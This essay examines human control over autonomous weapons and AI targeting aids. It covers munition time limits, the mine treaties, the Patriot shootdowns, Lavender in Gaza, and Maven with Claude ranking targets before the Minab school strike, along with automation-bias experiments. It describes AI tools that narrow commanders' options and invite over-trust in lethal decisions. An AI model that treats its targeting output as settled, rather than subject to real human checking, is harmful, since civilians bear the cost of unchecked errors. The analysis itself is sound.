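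Shorter time limits make a wrong guess less harmful. Suppose an army launches six munitions an hour and loses contact with all of them, and a ceasefire begins at noon. With a two-hour limit, up to twelve munitions are still searching for targets at noon, and the last may strike just before 2 p.m. With a twenty-minute limit, only two are still searching, and both expire by 12:20. Commanders usually know in advance when a ceasefire will start, so they can also stop launching early enough for every munition to expire first, but they get no such notice of a surrender.

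When an object's use changes, headquarters may learn of it within minutes or never. For example, the enemy may return a bus it had taken for military use to its ordinary route. Recalling the weapon helps only if headquarters learns of the change quickly, and a time limit only reduces the chance that the change comes before the strike. The ICRC therefore holds that recall and time limits do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions.

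### What the mine treaties required

States have faced this problem before with mines, which can outlast the war. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, China's delegate reported that mines left over from the Russo-Japanese War had killed several hundred Chinese sailors and fishermen. The convention on sea mines that followed was the first of four main agreements:

| Agreement | Mines covered | What it required |
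|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII, 1907 | Contact mines at sea | Drifting mines must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them, and anchored mines as soon as they break loose. States must do their utmost to remove their mines when the war ends. |
| CCW Protocol II, 1980 | Landmines | An army that scatters mines by aircraft or artillery must either record their location accurately or fit a mechanism that neutralises them once they no longer serve their military purpose. |
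| CCW Amended Protocol II, 1996 | Landmines | At least 90% of scattered anti-personnel mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Hand-laid ones need the same devices unless the army fences, marks and monitors the area. |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Anti-personnel landmines | States may not use, make, stockpile or transfer them, and must clear those already in the ground. |

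The 1907 rule on drifting mines suits autonomous weapons well because its one-hour limit starts when the user loses control. A similar rule for a loitering munition would start the countdown when its radio link failed. The operator could let the munition continue while still able to stop it, and would know that it would soon become harmless if contact was lost.

If an army scatters 10,000 mines that just meet the 1996 standard, a thousand may still be live after a month and ten after four months. That is a great improvement on mines that last for decades, but most states did not think it was enough for anti-personnel mines and turned to a complete ban in 1997. The ICRC cites this history in support of its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

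The history also supports a narrower conclusion, because states kept anti-vehicle mines, which remain lawful although they cannot recognise surrender. Sparrow expects defenders of autonomous weapons to make this point, but he doubts that the comparison with mines can settle the matter. Still, a timer and a ban address different dangers. A timer that never fails to make a mine harmless after 30 days protects a farmer who crosses the field in the second month, but it doesn't protect a soldier who crosses on the second day with his hands up.

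Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they fear a Russian attack. Armies already knew the value of these mines when states banned them. The ICRC thinks prohibitions work best when they come before a weapon reaches the battlefield, as did the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers.

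## Whether human approval protects civilians in practice

Timers and recall limit what a weapon can do after activation. Requiring a person to approve each strike is a stricter safeguard. Armed forces have long used this arrangement, and it has sometimes failed badly.

Most of the evidence concerns decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. It can show whether an approver catches a mistake that comes from a machine or a database, but not how often an autonomous weapon would pick the wrong target. Anews points out that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack, which also makes it hard to know how much the approvers did.

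### The Patriot missiles of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies whatever its radar tracks. As with Phalanx, the crew can approve each shot or let the system fire by itself. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq.

On 23 March 2003 the crew of a Patriot missile battery in Kuwait approved a shot that destroyed a British Tornado jet returning from a mission and killed both crew members aboard. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

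On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the software had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers readied but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to the automatic settings. Two accidents are too few to show whether human approval makes such mistakes rarer. But a person did approve the shot that killed the Tornado's crew, and approval did not help because the operators could see only a symbol on a screen that meant "missile", not the aircraft itself. If the symbol was right, hesitating could have killed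 the operators.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The decision-support systems that Israel's army has used in Gaza include Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which suggests buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender, which handles information about people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on statements from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The army acknowledged that the system exists but rejected most of the account's other claims. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes parts of the exchange.

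| | Abraham's sources | The army's position |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected fighters | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
| Review | Officers often took about 20 seconds, mainly to check that the target was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Errors | About 10% of the people marked were not fighters | The published figures are "baseless in fact" |
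| Civilian deaths allowed | 15 or 20 for a junior fighter, and more than 100 for a senior commander | Commanders assess the expected harm and advantage for each target |

The claim about civilian deaths has the best independent support. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli army order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack that day but said it had followed the law.

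The claim about review times is more doubtful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites later reporting by The Washington Post and concludes that the claim was probably incorrect. It argues that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the officers were not rubber-stamping, but their superiors had decided in advance how many mistakes to tolerate.

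According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, the army's principle is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. The article also lists over-trust in AI among the challenges. A commander could follow the principle and still trust AI too much, because the principle does not determine how carefully the commander decides.

If Abraham's figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake. Spending 20 seconds on each name would take about 206 hours. Twenty officers working eight hours a day could spend ten minutes on each name and finish in about 39 days. That is slow for an army at war but not impossible, so very short reviews, if they happened, were a choice about staff and speed. Being on the list did not mean that a strike followed, so nobody can work out from these figures how many people died by mistake.

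The number of targets matters even if every one is lawful. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives the example of intelligence staff who find a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty in a day. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone because they could not find or reach them. An officer can still refuse a recommendation, but a full target list removes that accidental limit. Shereshevsky presents this as theory and leaves open whether an army in such a bitter war would have destroyed less without the software.

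### Maven and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Their staff relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates that day and used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. Planners had begun choosing targets before the war, so the average of about one target every 86 seconds does not measure how long anyone spent on each.

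One of the targets was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts put the death toll as high as 168. The reports suggest that people sent the missiles to fixed coordinates, so an autonomous weapon did not choose the target.

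The facts about the site are well established because anyone can check them. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, less than 100 yards from a naval base. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school had separate entrances and walls between it and the base. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website.

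The explanation of how it became a target depends on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who spoke to reporters. They describe several failures:

- The main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.
- The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to finalise targets. Maven reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes.
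- Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.
- Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. The officials do not know whether a review would have caught the mistake.

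There is disagreement over how much the software was to blame. According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Former officials who spoke to the news site Semafor blamed people for supplying Maven with outdated data. Both statements fit the officials' account, but neither explains why the staff believed the software was checking something it was not.

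The available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the Minab school strike by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His belief is very likely correct, given American procedure, but it is not a finding.

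A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The US investigation began in March and, according to the officials, had been nearly complete for months by September. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November.

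If the officials are right, approval failed at Minab because everyone who approved the target relied on the same record. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all traditionally take part in such a decision. If the record is outdated, a lawyer can correctly conclude that attacking a naval headquarters is lawful and still approve the bombing of a school. Suppose five reviewers each catch four out of five wrong targets. If they work from separate evidence, only about one wrong target in 3,000 would get past all of them. But if all five read the same outdated entry, the last four add almost no protection.

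### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion more readily than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested for both in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received right or wrong advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with civilians of similar age and education from the first study.

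In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with every image marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to remember which it was, hear a robot's randomly chosen opinion, and decide whether to fire a missile. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed Australian officer cadets short films of someone approaching friendly troops and asked them to choose whether to shoot. Some films carried AI labels, which could be wrong.

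*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the study closest to real targeting. They built a replica of a real military targeting system and tested it on Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice themselves? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
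| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Only in the easier rounds | Changed their answer 23% of the time after advice, right or wrong |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Yes, in the rounds analysed for errors | Switched to a wrong AI answer in an estimated 8% of cases (cadets) and 18% (civilians) |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 civilians | No, only from memory | Reversed their judgement in 58% and 67% of cases when the robot disagreed |
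| Dobos and colleagues | 81 officer cadets | Yes, on film | No detectable effect of the labels |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 military personnel | More so when given extra detail | Less willing to approve strikes on AI information than on an officer's; extra detail closed the gap |

People seem to defer most when they cannot check for themselves. Holbrook's participants were unsure of what they had seen, and those who deferred to the robot had been only about 50% confident in their first answer. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. The Australian cadets could see whether the person on screen had a rifle or a camera, and they ignored the labels, but their experiment had only 81 participants and could have missed a modest effect. A commander who approves a target from a file is more like Holbrook's participants,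 who relied on memory, than the cadets, who watched a film.

Kahn and colleagues' best-known figures, that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%, are lower than those in the table because they are percentages of a total that includes trials in which the advice was right. The table uses their estimates for wrong advice alone. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which probably overstates aversion to the AI's advice. The number of trials is about what one would expect if they had counted every easy round with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had no reason to change it.

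The Israeli result is the strongest evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests, especially since reluctance was greatest when many civilians were at risk. But it measures willingness to approve a strike, and an officer who approves fewer AI recommendations is not necessarily better at spotting the wrong ones. Shereshevsky himself warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

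None of these experiments reproduced the pressures of a career or a war. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* points out that a commander who wrongly overrules the software may look reckless, while one who follows it can claim to have used the best tool available. Human approval can also fail when the approver doesn't trust the software too much. War on the Rocks (2026) describes AI-assisted planning that narrows a commander's options before the commander knows a choice has been made. Someone who chooses carefully among ten proposed targets may never consider a target left off the list, or the option of waiting a day.

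### What makes approval more careful

Training may help, but the evidence is indirect. The West Point cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. They also did much better in the practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues allowed for this difference in their analysis but do not claim to have shown that training made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice. Cadets responded sensibly to what they were told about the adviser's reliability, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when told it had been thoroughly tested and 4.6% when told testing was unfinished.

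People who know a little about AI may defer to it more than people who know almost nothing. In Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice. The chance was 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A one-day course on a targeting system could therefore make officers rely on it more.

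Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive the machine's advice, or giving advice only on request. These measures reduced over-reliance in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. But deciding first helps only if people have good evidence to decide on. Holbrook's own participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed their answer when it disagreed.

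In the Israeli experiments, giving more detail about the sources of a recommendation closed the gap between AI and human advice. This is useful if the AI is right, but if the sources are outdated, as they apparently were at Minab, showing more detail about them could make a wrong target more convincing.

The protection human approval gives civilians depends on how carefully people check the AI's targets, as well as how much they trust it. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, yet also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Fact-checking is very different from approving strikes, but an officer with hundreds of targets to approve could plausibly distrust the AI and still not check its targets closely.

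The Cove proposes procedures that address some of these problems. A second officer would have to approve riskier strikes. A lawyer would ask whether evidence "independent of the AI" shows that the target is lawful, and what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds. These proposals are untested, but the lawyer would be right to ask about independent evidence, because asking at Minab would have led someone to look at a recent image.

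### Stricter control or better machines

Campaigners for human control can argue from these cases that approval does little to protect civilians unless the approver has evidence that does not come from the system making the recommendation, time to study it, and freedom to refuse. Minab is strong evidence that approval fails without those conditions, but it does not show that approval works with them. The argument also applies to autonomous weapons. Adding an operator who sees only "howitzer, 94%" and a button would take a munition outside the definition of an autonomous weapon without making the village below much safer. Tight limits on where and how long the munition may search could protect the villagers better.

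Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that human judgment is a poor standard and that machines might do better. In August 2021, people misidentified the target of an American drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians. People can also reject correct information from a machine, as the crew of USS Vincennes did in 1988. If human approval allows such mistakes, requiring it could lead to more deaths.

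Both conclusions depend on how often the system picks a wrong target and how many of those mistakes reviewers catch, and nobody has those figures. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, ten of them wrong. A reviewer who catches eight of the mistakes leaves two wrong strikes, while one who catches a single mistake leaves nine. A better system that proposes five wrong targets and has no reviewer would do more harm than the original system with the first reviewer, but less than with the second.

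Military Times reports that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time. Bloomberg reported a similar figure in 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts doing the same kind of work. Newer software may be better. At Minab, however, the error was in a database, and object recognition was probably not the problem. An autonomous weapon programmed to destroy whatever stood at those coordinates would also have hit the school, but one that first had to recognise a warship or a radar might not have fired.

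Machines could do more good by checking people's work. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for signs that a target is unsuitable, and a person familiar with the work told reporters that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Targeting experts have suggested automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, according to NDTV. Fatigue would not affect such checks, even at the nine-hundredth target. This supports building better decision-support systems, but it is not a reason to remove the person who can still refuse.

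### A fair comparison, and why nobody can make it

Comparing the records of people and machines would be misleading, because militaries give them different work. Phalanx guns fire at missiles over the sea, while pilots and drone crews attack people in towns. A fair test would use the same targets and information for both.

An army could test whether human approval protects civilians by taking old target files, removing everything learned after the decision, and giving them to an ordinary targeting staff, a staff with AI recommendations, and a machine working alone. The files would have to include places that nobody attacked, since a record of strikes leaves out the mistakes that people avoided. Independent investigators who did not know which group had made each decision would establish what was at each place. Counting only the unlawful targets each group approved would give a perfect score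 to a system that never attacked, so the investigators would also count the lawful targets each group missed.

The test would have to be large. If people wrongly approved 2% of the files and the machine 1%, the army would need about 2,300 files to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The test would have to measure deaths and injuries as well as mistakes. If the school at Minab had been the only wrong target among the first day's thousand, the error rate would have been only 0.1%, even though that strike killed at least 123 children.

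Tests on old files would not show how an autonomous weapon behaves in smoke, under jamming or against decoys. To learn that, an army would need to run field trials and then investigate real strikes carefully, including by interviewing survivors and visiting the site where possible.

Armed forces have reasons to keep such data secret. Target files reveal intelligence sources, and an enemy could learn how to defeat a weapon from a list of the conditions in which it fails. Armed forces also have less respectable reasons, since an honest count of civilian deaths exposes a government to criticism and its officers to possible prosecution. Often no count exists, because nobody investigated on the ground. Official and independent totals can differ greatly. Holbrook and colleagues note that official reports acknowledge hundreds of civilian deaths from American drone strikes, while independent estimates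 reach the low thousands.

A government could allow some comparisons without revealing its targets. Investigators with security clearance could run the test on old files and publish only the error rates and the estimated harm. No government is publicly known to have done this.
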